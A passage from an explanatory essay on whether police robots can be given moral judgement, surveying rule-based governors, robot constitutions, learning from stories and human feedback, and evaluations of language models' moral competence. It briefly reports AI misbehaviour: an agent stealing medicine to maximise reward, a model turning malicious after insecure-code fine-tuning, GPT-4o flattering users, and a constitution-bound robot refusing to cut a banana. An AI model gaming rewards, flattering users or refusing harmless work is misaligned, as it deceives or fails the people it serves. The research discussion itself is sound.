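That is the right result, but somebody had to decide beforehand that a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The prohibition also protects the site, not the mourners. If the same people had gathered round a grave in an open field, this rule would not have stopped the attack, though another might have. The team tested the governor only in simulation and assumed that the robot could identify legitimate targets, which they acknowledged was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. The police equivalent would be to assume that the robot can already identify whether the man outside the shop is dangerous.

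Arkin's team also wrote a rule for what happens after a mistake. The robot keeps a running score, which they call guilt, and loses access to its weapons as the score rises, starting with the most destructive. In one simulation, it predicted no civilian deaths and no excessive damage when it bombed a target, but two civilians died and a building was badly damaged. The robot's guilt became 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75, out of a maximum of 100. The two deaths contributed only 1.5 points, while civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed contributed 37.5. The 0.75 multiplier reflects the mission's importance, and a more important mission would have meant less guilt for the same deaths. The team chose these numbers arbitrarily to show that the mechanism worked, and anyone who put it to real use would have to defend them.

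### Simulating a rescue

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used hardly any rules. They built a small wheeled robot that could predict the results of its own movements and someone else's. Every half second, a program simulated about 30 possible moves ten seconds ahead and rated the danger of each, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal.

In their example, a person is walking towards a hole. If the robot stands still or turns left, it is safe but the person falls in, an outcome rated 10 for danger. If it moves ahead and to the right, it bumps into the person at low speed, which is rated 4 for both of them but keeps the person out of the hole. The robot protects itself if all its options leave the person equally safe. Otherwise it picks the option least dangerous for the person, so here it chooses the collision.

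In the experiments a second robot, which could not detect the hole, stood in for the person. The rescuer intercepted it every time. The team then sent two such robots towards the hole at once and ran the test 33 times. The rescuer saved at least one of them in about 58% of runs, including 9% in which it saved both, and saved neither in roughly two runs in five. In one failed run it switched back and forth between the two and arrived too late for either, because nothing in its program favoured one over the other. Its successes were largely luck, because small differences in starting position and timing sometimes made the danger to one robot show up first, which broke the tie.

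A programmer could fix the dithering with one line, such as "if in doubt, save the nearer one", but would have to foresee the problem first. These robots also worked in a world that was about as simple as possible. The hole was virtual, an external tracking system gave the rescuer the position of everything, and a laptop ran the simulation. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* claims only that such a robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, which seems right. Sharkey notes that Vanderelst and Winfield later programmed a similar robot, just as easily, to compete with its partner or deceive it. She thought both Winfield's robots and Arkin's governor might be closer to Moor's cash machine than to an agent that reasons about ethics.

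### Trying to program a police rule on firearms

These systems dealt with 18 versions of one medical dilemma, a simulated battlefield and a hole in the floor. Police work is much broader, but it has written rules on force, and some are short enough to look programmable. Principle 9 of the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials (1990) permits officers to fire at someone in self-defence or to defend others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and in a few related cases, such as stopping a very serious crime that gravely threatens life. In every case, less extreme means must be insufficient, and officers may intentionally kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

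For the man with the screwdriver, a first draft of the program might allow the robot to fire only if he poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury to someone, nothing less extreme would stop him, and firing is the last resort.

A programmer could define "imminent threat" by things a robot can measure, such as a man holding a pointed object, facing someone within a few metres and moving closer. But the man may be deaf in one ear, and may turn his good ear towards the robot's voice and step closer to hear it. The robot would then record an approach with a weapon when he was only trying to understand what it was saying. To tell the two apart, the robot would have to work out what he intends, which the measurements were supposed to make unnecessary.

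Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, argues that a designer might be able to build a robot that recognises raised hands, but that programming the legal guidelines on force is much more challenging and subtle. Even a perfect detector of raised hands would help only people who surrender in the usual way. The man outside the shop may not hear the order, a frightened child may not understand it, and someone with a paralysed arm may be unable to raise both hands. Programmers can write an exception for each of these people, but the robot still has to recognise them. Asaro called on researchers to adopt a moratorium on designing robots that use violent force against people.

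Principle 10 raises the same problem. It generally requires officers to give a clear warning, with time for the person to heed it, unless this would be too risky or clearly pointless. The officer outside the shop has shouted two warnings. A program that counts warnings would treat the requirement as met, even though the man may not have heard either of them.

The necessity condition requires the robot to predict whether anything short of shooting the man would stop him. Winfield's rescuer could make predictions like this because the other robot drove straight ahead at a known speed, but a confused man might either calm down or panic when he hears his sister's name. The program can also test only the options somebody has listed. If "switch off the siren" and "ask the sister to talk to him" are missing, it may find no alternative to shooting when an officer could still try both.

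One part of the last-resort condition is easy to program. A robot has no life to protect, so its programmer can delete self-defence from the list of reasons to fire. If nobody else is in danger, the robot then never fires at the man, and this rule is simple and right. The condition is harder to apply when a woman steps out of the next doorway. Whether shooting is now unavoidable depends on whether she can get back inside, whether the man is reaching for her or past her, and whether the robot could put itself between them. It may also depend on whether the robot caused the crisis by driving up to the man too fast. Like the program's other two conditions, this one requires the judgement the program was meant to replace.

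### Objections, and how far the replies succeed

Sharkey summarises several objections that the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised to Arkin's governor in 2011. One is that many of the rules it relies on are vague or contradict one another. He gave the example of a rule that allowed troops in Kosovo to open fire on someone "about to commit an act which endangers life" if they had no other way to prevent it. A robot would need to understand people's intentions to follow this rule, as it would with Principle 9. Matthias also pointed out that commanders can adjust or override the governor if they think the military need is great enough, so he thought "ethical advisor" would be a better name. He also objected that the governor, unlike a soldier, cannot question its orders.

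Arkin and colleagues have at least partial answers. If the identification of a target is too uncertain, the robot can manoeuvre for a better look before doing anything else. An operator who wants to lift the weapons ban triggered by a high guilt level may have to take responsibility explicitly and submit to an outside review, which is more than many commanders face. The governor also blocks some attacks, but it cannot do so because a rule is wrong, and Matthias is right that a good soldier should sometimes refuse for that reason.

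Vagueness is a problem for nearly all rules, not only military ones. Legal philosophers say that ordinary words have an "open texture", meaning that no definition settles in advance every case to which they might apply. H. L. A. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Words such as "imminent", "serious" and "insufficient" are even vaguer than "vehicle".

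One reply is that most cases are clear, so a robot could handle those and refer the rest to a person. This works well when the robot can recognise an unclear case, as a cash machine does when it can't read a damaged card. But a robot that has wrongly classified the man's silence as a refusal will treat the case as clear, so it won't refer it to a person.

Jonathan Dancy made a more radical objection in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). He defends particularism, the view that good moral judgement does not depend on general principles. His main argument is that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if you discover that they stole it from the library. Outside the shop, a man's failure to obey two orders would normally be some reason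 to treat him as dangerous. If he is deaf, it is not, and it may instead be a reason to stop shouting and back away.

If Dancy is right, MedEthEx has a more basic problem than its scores. It is built on the assumption that satisfying a duty more fully never counts against an action, so it can't represent a feature that counts for an action in one case and against it in another.

Defenders of principles answer that the programmer has described the feature too crudely. Disobeying a lawful order counts against someone only if they do it knowingly, and the deaf man didn't. Dancy can reply that the new description will have exceptions too. For example, knowingly refusing to step away from a child who is having a seizure is no sign of danger. The defenders can refine the description again, and it is hard to see how either side would win. A programmer doesn't need to know who is right, because either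 way each refinement requires someone who already understands why the last version went wrong, and the robot has to act before every exception has been found.

I think the better defence of rules is practical. In a narrow job, a feature of the situation may count the same way nearly every time, even if it wouldn't in every job, so a reminder robot can manage with a few rules. People can also read a written rule, challenge it in court and change it for every robot at once, which is much of what Davis wanted when he asked the police to publish their policies. Prohibitions are also far easier to write than instructions about when to act. "Never fire unless another person is in danger" leaves a lot unspecified, but it would rule out some terrible mistakes.

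### Constitutions for robots

In 2009, roboticists said they didn't build Isaac Asimov's three laws (don't harm people, obey them, protect yourself, in that order) into robots because the laws were in English and nobody knew how to program that. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) recalls the remark because language models have removed this obstacle. A robot "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language that developers put in front of the model's other instructions. A separate model can then check a proposed action and the camera image against these rules. This second model does much the same job as Arkin's governor, but nobody has to translate "harm" into logic.

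The Google DeepMind researchers mostly had AI models write the rules. They began with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator added it to the picture. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, and rules to prevent the bad ones. To improve a rule, the model generated a case in which the rule went wrong and amended the wording. For example, Asimov's first law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended law refers to minimising harm.

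They tested the constitutions on the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether a given instruction is undesirable. Some questions used the altered photographs, others came from American hospital reports of injuries, and others were dilemmas, including some from science fiction. The score is how often the model agreed with human raters, and guessing would get about 50%. The researchers also ran an adversarial version, in which they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to obey its constitution. These are some of the results for the model Gemini 1.5 Pro:

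| Rules given to the model | Normal test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| A two-line "good person" constitution, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The headline result, 84.3%, is the average of the two figures in the bottom row. In normal use, the longest constitution improved on no constitution by only about four points. Even that gain may be overstated, because the model without rules had to answer a more ambiguous question. A constitution of under a thousand characters did slightly better than one of almost 300,000. Amending Asimov's laws ten times made them worse. The long list made a big difference only when the model had been deliberately made to reverse good and bad. So these rules look much more useful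 as protection against a corrupted model than as a source of judgement for a sound one.

A sound model can still misapply a rule. In a live demonstration, the system refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution told it to be careful with fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues concede that no constitution can be perfect and that a robot needs common sense to interpret one. One of their generated constitutions tells the robot not to make assumptions about a situation "without sufficient evidence" and to ask when instructions are unclear. That would be good advice outside the shop, but "sufficient" is as open to interpretation as "imminent", and the robot would still have to realise that the man's silence needed explaining. The language model now does the interpreting that Arkin and the Andersons left to people, so the quality of the robot's decisions depends largely on the model.

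DeepMind's follow-up, ASIMOV-2.0, tested more of the skills a robot would need to apply rules in a physical setting. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) found that the leading models of September 2025 correctly named the most likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. The models were worse at judging how an action would change the risk, and the best scored 74%. Two of the three leading models did far worse at recognising risks in video than in text. When given a robot's physical limits, such as the maximum weight it could lift, and asked to point to suitable objects in a picture, models broke those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

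One of the video tests comes close to the question of imminence. The models had to mark the last moment at which a robot could have stepped in to prevent an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, coming within half a second of the human answer in 56% of clips. The clips were easier to judge than a street encounter because they showed accidents, so nobody's intentions were in doubt, and because the researchers had removed those on which the human raters' timings differed widely.

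*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google's latest reasoning model for robots as its safest yet at following physical constraints and at stopping when people come too close. The announcement also introduced a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, but gave no scores for it. The benchmark measures whether the model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. A robot would need that last ability to refer unclear cases to an officer.

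*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after they go into use, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic tests how a model behaves but does not establish what a particular robot has authority to do at a particular site. Even if the model scored perfectly, a police force would have to decide that itself. Written rules work well for this purpose, because they can list the places the robot may enter and the things it may never do to anyone.

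## Can moral judgement be learned from examples?

Police recruits study the rules on force, but they learn how to apply them mostly from other people. They copy experienced officers and rehearse with actors, and sergeants correct them when they make mistakes on the street. A bottom-up approach would train a machine in a similar way, so that nobody has to define "imminent threat" for it.

### How people learn it

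Aristotle thought people acquire virtues much as they acquire crafts. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he wrote that we become just by doing just acts, as builders learn to build by building. Philosophers call this habituation. He added that people also become bad builders by building, so a learner needs a good teacher.

Malle's Robohub article describes two ways children pick up norms. Infants notice what people regularly do, and then how others react when somebody does something else. The reaction, from fury to a shrug, shows whether the norm is a strict rule or a mere convenience. Observation can't teach children about things nobody around them does or places they have never been, so adults also show them what to do, tell them, and demand that they do it. Children accept this teaching partly because they care so much about approval.

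Adults also learn by taking responsibility. A new officer patrols with a trainer, who lets her make more of the decisions over the months. She has to explain her arrests to a sergeant and sometimes to a court, and if she injures a man who hadn't heard her, she has to live with that.

Aristotle thought virtue required more than habit. Someone can write a grammatical sentence by luck, or because another person dictated it, without knowing grammar. In the same way, a just act shows a just character only if the person knows what they are doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled disposition. This is close to the difference between moral performance and moral competence. Aristotle also described each virtue as a mean between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness, but he gave no formula for finding it. The officer outside the shop could err by waiting too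 long or by not waiting long enough.

Imitation is the easiest part of this for a machine to copy, because it can study more examples than any recruit will see in a career. Correction also works, in the form of a numerical reward or penalty, which can change the machine's behaviour even if it doesn't care about approval. Practice is a problem outside a simulator because, as *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) points out, a machine that learns on the job may do harm until it has finished learning.

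Responsibility is the hardest part of moral judgement to copy. Sharkey reports Malle's view that a robot would only need to receive blame and take it into account in its later actions. Blame could then correct the robot's behaviour, but the robot has no job, savings or liberty to lose, so a person would still have to answer for the injured man.

### Raising a robot

Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, suggested that people might have to raise robots in human surroundings, as they raise children, because robots might not encounter enough moral situations any other way. Whoever raised a future police robot this way would have to put up with its mistakes for years.

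Malle later proposed a shortcut in which the robot would watch existing film and television while people helped it sort what it saw. The footage would have to include reactions to bad behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, and it would have to resemble real police work. A robot that learned policing from television would see many gunfights but would rarely see an officer waiting because no action was needed.

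Malle says a robot should learn the norms of its community, as people implicitly expect a newborn to. This works for a care home, but a patrol robot has at least two communities, the police station and the neighbourhood, and they may disagree about how to treat a man who doesn't answer.

### A care robot with adjustable character

Some researchers have tried to implement the other parts of Aristotle's account as well as habit. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) gave a simulated care robot a stock of expert judgements and a "character". They used a version of the medication dilemma the Andersons had worked on. A resident puts off a reminder once, then acknowledges it but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can report this to a care worker at once, only record it, or remind the resident again.

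The robot has two rules: obey the resident, and report anyone who acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. It estimates how each option would affect the resident's wellbeing and autonomy, then finds the most similar cases in a library of past cases. For each case, a practitioner with more than ten years' experience in care homes had judged how acceptable the action was and whether wellbeing or autonomy was the reason. Finally, the robot checks its character, which has three settings: how much it favours autonomy, how much it favours wellbeing, and how much risk it will take. It may break a rule only if the library supports doing so and the exception fits its character.

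This system models fairly well how an official bends a rule for someone's sake, and an inspector can trace each decision back to the cases behind it. However, its search for similar cases can compare only the features that somebody chose to record. If a police version recorded weapons, distance and disobedience but not whether the person could hear, the closest matches for the man with the screwdriver would be armed people who had defied an order. The character settings are also a worry, because the operator fixes the mean in advance, whereas Aristotle expected a wise person to find it in each situation. A police chief under pressure could turn up the appetite for risk on every robot in the city.

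*Robots are not ethical like people* (Mabaso, 2020) proposes that robots should learn by following morally admirable people, which means somebody has to choose those people. Bittner thought the patrol officers he admired were a minority, so a robot that copied the average officer would not learn to act like them.

### An agent that learned not to steal

Robots can get examples more easily from stories than from living among people. In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) used stories to train a software agent in Pharmacy World, a simple simulated town with a house, a bank, a clinic, a doctor's office and a pharmacy. The agent had to bring medicine home. If it earned a reward only for doing so, it would tend to steal the medicine, because that took the fewest steps.

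The researchers charted the steps in an ordinary trip to the pharmacy and the orders in which they could happen. They generated 213 stories from the chart and combined them into a branching tree so the agent could track its place in a story. Whenever the agent continued one of the stories, it earned 10 points, scaled by the share of stories that included that step. It lost a point for any other action. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent got a prescription, withdrew money, bought the strong medicine and went home. When neither the clinic nor the doctor gave it a prescription, it bought a weaker medicine that didn't need one.

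In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl showed people replays of this agent and of one that earned points only for bringing medicine home. In 74 of 108 comparisons, viewers found the story-trained agent more humanlike. The researchers then deleted single steps from the story tree. The agent usually still behaved acceptably, but it went back to stealing when the missing step was withdrawing the money or buying either medicine.

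The agent stole because buying took two actions, asking for the item and paying, while stealing took one. Without a reward for paying, the agent lost 2 points by buying and 1 by stealing. It also stole when the team used software to match the story's words to the agent's possible actions. The software matched "buy strong drugs" with picking them up as well as with purchasing them, so the agent took the drugs without paying unless the reward for purchasing was high enough.

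The agent had therefore learned that buying earned more reward, but not why the pharmacist might mind. In Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Riedl called the technique a primitive first step towards general moral reasoning. Stories also leave out a lot of detail. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) makes this point about driving, and it also applies to a street encounter, where the officer's distance from the man and the side he approaches from both matter.

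Frazier and colleagues took stories that already had moral labels from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. They removed the names from 1,387 sentences and trained language models on half of them to tell which character each sentence described. One model, BERT, scored 61% on the other half without this training and 91% with it. Twenty people who tried the same task scored 82%. BERT was better than people at predicting how the comic's writers labelled behaviour, but this does not show that it had better moral judgement.

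The team also tested the models on plots from a 1920s writers' manual and from science fiction, using labels from paid volunteers. They discarded sentences on which the volunteers disagreed too much, leaving 555 of 900 from the manual and 445 of 800 from science fiction. This made the data cleaner but removed the cases where judgement is most needed. A follow-up, *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021), used such a model's output as a second reward, alongside the reward for finishing a task. In three text-based game worlds, the resulting agents still did the task, and people saw them as better behaved.

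### Working backwards from choices

Most good officers never write down their values, but their actions show some of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that machines should start out uncertain about human values and learn them by watching people choose, as Sharkey describes. The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Russell and Andrew Ng argued in 2000 that a reward is often a much more compact description than the behaviour itself, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

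The machine needs some assumption about how values lead to choices. A common one is

P(action) ∝ exp(Q),

where Q is the value the chooser is taken to place on the action, including its later consequences, and exp(Q) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power Q. The chooser can take any action but takes the more valuable ones more often. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a form of noisy optimality.

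Suppose an officer stops ten drivers for the same minor offence, warns eight and fines two. He chose warnings four times as often as fines, so

exp(Q of warning) ÷ exp(Q of fining) = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

Dividing the two exponentials gives exp of the difference between the Qs, so that difference must be ln 4, or about 1.39. The calculation gives only the difference, because values of 1.39 and 0 fit the ten stops exactly as well as 101.39 and 100. The difference also depends on how consistent the officer is assumed to be. A version of the formula multiplies Q by a number that stands for consistency, and doubling that number halves the difference to about 0.69.

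More importantly, the gap doesn't reveal why he prefers warnings. He may be merciful and warn people who would struggle to pay. He may be lazy, if a fine means twenty minutes of forms. Or he may let off people he knows. Each motive could produce eight warnings and two fines, but they would lead him to act differently in new circumstances:

| His motive | A stranger who can't afford a fine | A rich friend | Fines become as quick as warnings |
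|---|---|---|---|
| Mercy | Warns | Fines | Carries on as before |
| Laziness | Usually warns | Usually warns | Fines many more people |
| Favouritism | Fines | Warns | Carries on as before |

A machine may not need to know why an officer gave a warning if it will only ever repeat his job under the same conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2004 result that, for one common type of reward, a machine can imitate an expert without identifying what the expert values. But paperwork is not a burden to a robot as it is to an officer. If the officer gave warnings because he was too lazy to fill in forms, and the robot mistook this for mercy, it would go on giving warnings for a reason he never had.

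Researchers could collect more varied data by recording what each driver earns and whether the officer knows them, and by observing whether the officer's decisions change when the paperwork does. They can also model people's mistakes explicitly, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists several studies in which this improved the inference. But if everyone the officer knows is also poor, observation alone cannot show whether the officer is being merciful or favouring people they know.

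*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that a machine can't work out what someone wants just by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. The same behaviour fits an officer who likes giving warnings and is good at getting what he wants, and one who hates giving them but reliably fails to get what he wants. People reject the second explanation because they already know a lot about what humans want, and the machine has to get that knowledge from somewhere other than the ten stops.

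Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that this technique is not enough on its own, because a robot also needs to represent norms explicitly to reason about them and coordinate with people. For example, whether an officer has met the duty to warn before shooting depends on what happened in the previous seconds, which a machine that learns only from the present scene would miss. A court can also read an explicit norm, whereas, according to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the rewards that machines learn generally have no explicit link to particular human values.

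### Asking the crowd

Another approach is to ask many people directly what they think is right. In October 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, an online program that gave a moral verdict on whatever anyone typed. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang et al., 2021) describes the program, a language model trained on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations, most of them from crowd workers.

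Delphi handled some changes of context surprisingly well. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. On the researchers' own test, its answers matched people's judgements more than 90% of the time.

The public soon found Delphi's other errors. When asked whether to commit genocide if it made everybody happy, Delphi answered that you should. It labelled a white man walking towards you at night "okay" and a black man doing the same "concerning". The researchers revised the program and added warnings. The genocide answer probably arose because things that make everybody happy are nearly always fine in everyday examples, so that phrase outweighed the word "genocide". The answers about the two men are more worrying for police work, since only the man's race differed. Delphi is old now, and current models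 rarely make such crude errors, but it shows how a program can agree with people on ordinary cases because of cues that have little to do with what makes an act right.

### How developers train present models in values

Today's language models learn in several stages. The first, pretraining, is the closest anyone has come to Malle's film library. A model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, including novels, court judgments, advice columns and quarrels. It picks up how people talk about right and wrong, and can imitate either side.

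Developers then ask people to compare pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will choose, typically with the formula from the traffic example. If 8 raters in 10 prefer answer A to answer B, A's score should be about 1.39 higher. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that score highly. These scores are ambiguous in the same way as the officer's warnings, because raters may prefer an answer for its honesty, its length or its agreement with them.

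Written principles can replace some of this human labour. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a short principle, then also does much of the work of comparing answers. These principles shape the model during training, whereas DeepMind's robot constitutions were instructions for a model that had already been trained.

More recently, developers have tried to teach the reasons behind the principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, most of which explains what the company wants and why. The company keeps a few absolute prohibitions for potentially catastrophic cases but otherwise generally prefers judgement to rules, partly because a narrow rule can teach a broad and unwanted lesson. A model that learned to recommend professional help whenever someone mentioned their feelings,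 even when this was no use to them, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people. A police officer who arrests people mainly to avoid complaints has the same fault. Claude also helps produce its own training material by writing conversations in which the constitution is relevant and ranking possible replies.

OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public account of how its models should behave. The new version is based on faithfulness to what people intend, along with avoiding harm, honesty, human agency and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that instructions cannot cover everything, so more capable models need judgement for the rest. It removed much of its detailed advice on style and is exploring ways to train models on why the principles matter.

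Some evidence suggests that the reason behind an example affects what a model learns from it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code without mentioning its security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions. Training had no such effect when the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a security class. The code was just as bad, but the assistant now had an innocent reason to write it. By analogy, a robot trained on an officer's warnings might learn something different if the examples included his reasons. It might also learn to recite good reasons without acting on them.

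Neither company treats the result as moral judgement that people can simply trust. Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to put human oversight above its own ethical views, because training may have gone wrong in ways that nobody, including Claude, has noticed. Claude may still refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, as a conscientious objector would, provided it doesn't deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it. This partly answers Matthias's objection that Arkin's governor could not question an order.

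### Objections to learning from examples

A machine that learns moral judgement from examples can also learn the prejudices of the people who supplied them. According to Sharkey, Riedl and Harrison hoped that if a machine read all the stories of a culture, the conforming ones would outweigh the subversive ones. This might offset the occasional admiring story about a bank robber, but it would not correct a prejudice that most of the writers shared, which would look exactly like a norm. Police records raise the same problem wherever officers have treated one group more harshly than another.

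Defenders can reply that people can edit examples. Frazier and colleagues removed racist and misogynistic plots from the writers' manual before using it, cutting it from 1,462 entries to 900. Developers can also correct every copy of a machine at once, whereas a police chief has to persuade officers one at a time. Children learn from prejudiced adults too, yet some grow up to reject what they learned, often after meeting other people and better arguments. A language model's training text contains plenty of other people's views and better arguments. These are good reasons to choose examples carefully and test the result rather than give up on learning. But these precautions help less when the editors share the prejudice, because they won't recognise what needs removing.

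A different objection is that popular opinion about what is right can be wrong. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) criticises using survey answers as a stand-in for moral facts. His main example is the Moral Machine experiment, which collected almost 40 million answers about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Three of its researchers then helped to propose that machines could make ethical decisions by aggregating such votes. LaCroix points out that a score on this kind of data measures how closely a program matches popular opinion.

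Training on people's approval can also make a well-behaved model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. A police robot trained on supervisors' ratings of its reports could likewise learn to write reports that please supervisors without improving its judgement.

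Developers would train a robot on human approval because nobody has a list of moral facts to use instead. Human learners start from approval too, and some approval is more reliable than the rest. Developers could ask for judgements and reasons from people who know the facts, have time to think and have heard from the person affected. This would be much better than collecting simple approval ratings, but it depends on somebody finding out what happened. If the man outside the shop never gets to explain that he is deaf in one ear, even careful judges may approve of his arrest, and the robot will learn to repeat their mistake.

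Rare emergencies are hard to learn from examples, even when the judges are excellent. LaCroix notes that self-driving cars have little training data on crashes because crashes are rare, and that learning systems have difficulty with unlikely but dangerous events. Suppose that one police encounter in 100,000 involves an armed person who can't hear. A collection of a million encounters would contain about ten such cases, and officers may have handled several of them badly. The collection would contain far more examples of armed people who heard an order and refused to obey it.

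Officers have little experience of such emergencies either, and many never fire a gun on duty. They prepare by rehearsing, and they draw on what they know about deafness and fear from the rest of their lives. A robot can rehearse far more often, and a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about deafness and fear. The lack of police examples is therefore less of a problem than it was for a system that started with no knowledge. A model that had learned the reasons for giving a warning might infer that a warning is useless if the man can't hear it.

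However, a simulator contains only the surprises its designers thought of. In 2018, a self-driving test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Its software kept changing how it classified her and did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. More practice with people who used the crosswalk would hardly have helped. Similarly, if every suspect in a police simulator can hear, a robot could train there indefinitely and still not consider that the man outside the shop might be deaf.

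## How good is the moral judgement of present AI systems?

A current language model asked why a man might ignore two shouted orders would probably suggest that he is deaf, and many people would find that answer impressive. UAB Reporter (2026) quotes the philosopher Joshua May as saying that, in recent studies, many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, even to that of the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. May still doubts that any present system has moral competence. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), he, Julia Haas and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, argue that good answers show only moral performance, because competence depends on why the model gave them, and existing tests don't establish that.

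### Why good answers are weak evidence

The text used to train models often includes the test questions, since it contains moral puzzles that experts have devised and commentary on the answers. The screwdriver case is fictional, but newspapers have reported real cases in which police hurt deaf people who didn't obey them, so a model that suggests the man is deaf may just be repeating a pattern from its training text. Haas and colleagues want evaluators to write new questions that models can't answer this way. For example, an evaluator could give the man outside the shop perfect hearing and put a loud generator next to him.

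Answers can also depend on the form of the question. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models gave different, sometimes opposite, answers to the same question depending on whether they replied briefly in their own words or picked from a list. Relabelling or reordering the options on a list can also reverse a model's choice. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by the Australian National University's MINT Lab that mostly covers older models, reports only 60% to 80% agreement when the same dilemma was worded differently. A robot's software might well present the lawful options to the model as a list, and their order could then affect whether the man is arrested.

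A competent model must also distinguish relevant details from irrelevant ones. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose varying many such details in each question, some relevant and some not, to see whether the answers change only when they should. An evaluator could move the man from the shop door to a crowded bus stop, which should affect the answer, and then change the brand of the screwdriver, which should not.

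Cultures differ about what is right, and even a well-designed test question can't avoid this problem. People might reasonably disagree, for example, about whether an officer should hand the man over to his family or to a hospital. Haas and colleagues think the world may need an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

Behavioural trials alone can't establish how good an AI system's moral judgement is for a job as open-ended as patrol work. Haas and colleagues argue that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

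### Noticing what matters

The people who write most published test cases have already picked out the facts that matter, which does much of the model's moral thinking for it. A dispatcher who passes on the sister's words does the same for the officer. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested how models perform without this help.

In the first experiment, six language models and 22 members of the public responded to 12 short cases from earlier research. Each had to list the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. On all five tasks, they rated every model's answers at least as highly as the public's.

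For the second experiment, the researchers made 12 new cases from unpublished stories. They removed morally loaded language and left the relevant facts among irrelevant details. They also recruited 586 new assessors and had 12 professional philosophers answer the cases. This time, three of the six models were worse than the public at spotting the relevant facts.

The researchers gave each model a score, β, with the public's answers set at zero. The chance that an assessor prefers the model's answer to the public's is then 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β). GPT-4o scored 0.33 on the published cases, which works out at 58%. These are the chances for the task of spotting what mattered:

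| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference from the public |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |

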